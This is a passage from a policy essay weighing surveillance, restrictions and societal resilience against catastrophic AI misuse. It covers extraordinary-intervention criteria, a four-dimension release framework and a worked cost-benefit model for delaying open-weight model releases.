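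Surveillance on this scale could also cause irreversible harm. A government that watches everyone can find its opponents before they organise, so citizens might never be able to remove it. Bostrom says almost nothing about such dangers, which he considers real but already well known. We therefore can't use the hypothesis to judge whether the surveillance would be better than the risk it is meant to reduce.

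In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that repression would create more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and by Bostrom's reasoning even doubling the apocalyptic residual would add only modestly to the risk. Ćirković instead proposes mapping possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. This would help defenders prepare, but attackers could also use a good map to find dangerous technologies.

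There are also ways other than surveillance to close a vulnerability. Bostrom himself says a vulnerability ends once protective technology can keep the damage acceptable at a reasonable cost. Good enough vaccines and respirators could do this for some engineered viruses. He also recommends narrower measures against biological risks, such as supplying DNA through a few closely monitored providers instead of letting anyone own a synthesis machine.

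### Does AI justify extraordinary intervention?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praises Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity, cars and the internet. But he asks what follows if they are wrong. If AI systems begin to build better AI systems, dangerous capabilities could develop far faster than with any earlier technology. Thompson notes that cars never turned themselves into fighter jets or viruses. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects this self-improvement to begin within two to ten years.

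According to Kapoor and Narayanan, Thompson also argues that AI is unusual because it can develop risks that even its developers don't know about. They read him as supporting "extraordinary" rules that would stop companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous, though they find him vague about what the rules would be.

Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of extraordinary intervention: acting on anticipated harm, restricting people who aren't directly responsible, and bypassing normal lawmaking. They think a measure needs stronger justification the more of these marks it has, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists.

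They support this with past attempts to control dangerous information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also tried to limit encryption software. It proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read encrypted messages and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software, but later gave up most of its limits.

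These cases show that governments can overestimate a danger and underestimate the harm a ban would do. They are weaker evidence about a capability that could help someone start a pandemic, since neither bomb recipes nor encryption put millions of lives at risk. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

Kapoor and Narayanan's more practical objection is that restrictions on AI would have to keep expanding as costs fell, whereas governments didn't have to rebuild the nuclear control regime every few years. They ask supporters of such restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for every new model or restrict where AI researchers can travel.

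Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against relying on restricted access alone. One breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences. Restriction may encourage such neglect, because politicians feel less pressure to pay for protection when they see no harm. Kapoor and Narayanan accept, however, that limiting access can help in the short run, and that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time.

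If nobody can predict the next danger, as Thompson fears, regulators won't know which models to restrict, and defenders won't know which specific defences to build. Testing before release makes sense on either view, as do general measures, such as backups and cleaner air, that don't depend on predicting the attack.

### Adaptation can be intrusive too

Kapoor and Narayanan present resilience as the option that spares liberty. By their own marks, however, some adaptation is at least partly extraordinary.

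| Measure | Acts on anticipated harm? | Restricts people who did nothing wrong? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open-weight releases by executive order | Yes, for catastrophic misuse | Yes | Yes |
| Law that requires DNA companies to screen orders | Yes, since nobody is known to have built a weapon this way | Yes, through checks and delays | No |
| Legal power for banks to hold suspicious payments | No, fraud is common | Yes, when the suspicion is wrong | No |
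| Identity checks before people download a model | Mostly | Yes | Depends on who imposes them |

The marks show each measure's type, but not how heavy a burden it imposes. A DNA company that checks a laboratory's address intrudes much less than a government that licenses every AI model. But small intrusions can add up. DNA suppliers keep records of orders, banks analyse payments, and Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and usage monitoring to move to the platforms that distribute open-weight models. If police could search all these records together, they would know a great deal about people who had never been suspects.

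Customer checks also exclude people with legitimate purposes. A community laboratory without a university address may struggle to buy DNA, and a bank may close the account of a customer whose unusual payments are legal. These people need a way to appeal, and firms should have to delete the records they collect after a fixed period. Checks are easier to justify at a step that few people take but a harmful plan requires. Few people order gene-length DNA, whereas identity checks for ordinary AI use would affect hundreds of millions of people and still miss anyone with a downloaded model.

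### Letting resilience set the limit for a release

Some proposals combine restriction with adaptation. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 uses four dimensions to decide whether to release a model.

| Dimension | What it covers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment (E) | Where people use the model, under which rules and with what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, unmonitored |
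| Threat source (T) | Who or what could cause harm | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability (C) | What the model can do that a harmful plan needs | Testers have to count abilities that a well-resourced team could add by further training |
| Societal resilience (R) | How well society withstands harm and recovers from it | Defenders can use and adapt the model too |

A release is unacceptable when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Publishing the weights makes E and T worse, so an open-weight model reaches that point at a lower capability than a closed one. Developers then sort models into three zones. They can publish the weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow models, and should suspend the release of red models.

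The framework has no unit or formula for comparing the four dimensions and relies on a "holistic judgment". Resilience (R) is particularly hard to judge. Preparedness scores failed to predict how badly the United States would fare in the COVID-19 pandemic. A country can also be ready for one threat and not another, as Britain may be for bank fraud but not for a new virus. Published weights reach every country, so a judgment based on the developer's own country would ignore the least prepared ones. Resilience can also fall after a release, for instance when a government cuts disease monitoring, and by then nobody can withdraw the model.

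The developer also has an incentive to estimate R highly, since a high estimate lets it publish. Independent tests of particular defences would be harder to skew than a general score. For example, before releasing a model that could help with engineered viruses, a developer could find out what share of disguised test orders DNA synthesis companies refuse. Tse and colleagues add that each release in a series can look acceptable while the combined risk grows, so developers should review the total risk periodically.

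*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives resilience a smaller role. It argues that each model's openness should depend on demonstrated safety, and that preparedness should reinforce controls on AI, never replace them. Some models might never be safe to publish, and models above a safety threshold could go only to verified researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved users.

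They also describe the main obstacle, which is that one company can withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes something similar. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterwards, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. That index doesn't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing the danger they posed.

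### When a delay is worth its cost

Delaying a release makes the most sense if the potential harm is severe and irreversible, defenders can finish a useful defence during the delay, and nobody else releases or leaks the capability before then. In a simple model, a delay is worth its cost if

h × f × S > k × d

Here h is the chance that the barrier holds for the whole delay, f is the chance that the defence is ready by the end, S is the expected loss that the defence would prevent, k is the monthly loss from withholding the model, and d is the length of the delay in months. Irreversibility raises S, because society can't limit the loss by repairing its defences after the first attack. Because h, f and S are multiplied together, even an enormous potential harm doesn't justify a delay that achieves nothing.

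Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is an example from software. Most harm from software attacks is repairable, so S is limited, but some defence was quick, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox in the first two weeks. The barrier also held fairly well, since the weights of a comparable model became public only about five months later.

In software, every repair helps, even if others remain to be made. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers could cause $1 billion of preventable damage, and that defenders remove half of what is left each month. The first month of delay saves $500 million, the second $250 million, the third $125 million and the fourth about $63 million. If each month of delay costs $100 million in lost uses, the best delay is three months. After that, defenders would mostly be waiting for people who never install updates, or for devices whose manufacturers no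 longer issue them.

Now suppose a developer wants to publish a model that could help novices make a dangerous virus. The missing defence is a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders, which might take two years to pass and enforce. Assume this law would remove a 0.1% chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion, so S is $10 billion, and that withholding the whole model again costs $100 million a month. The probabilities below are also invented.

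| Option | Chance that the barrier holds | Chance that the defence is ready | Expected benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer waits 6 months | 50% | 5% | $0.25 billion | $0.6 billion |
| One developer waits 24 months | 5% | 70% | $0.35 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All leading developers wait 24 months | 60% | 70% | $4.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| One developer withholds only the dangerous biology for 24 months | 5% | 70% | $0.35 billion | $0.12 billion |

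A developer acting alone can't wait long enough for the law, because a rival will probably publish its model first. Users could then switch to that model, so the table overstates the loss from a 24-month wait, but even six months of losses would exceed the benefit of waiting.

The last option is worthwhile because it costs little, at an assumed $5 million a month. The developer would publish a version trained without the most dangerous material and give vetted scientists access to the full one. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which this filtering resisted later tampering far better than safeguards added after training, and did not hurt performance on unrelated tasks. However, users may still supply some of the missing information themselves.

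A joint delay has by far the largest benefit, but it would need an agreement or a law that binds companies in several countries, including China. Such a law would restrict developers who had harmed nobody, to prevent a harm that hasn't happened, which gives it two of the three marks of extraordinary intervention. Legislators could limit the burden by restricting only models that fail a specific biological test, and by ending the restriction on a fixed date, or earlier if DNA suppliers refuse an agreed share of test orders.
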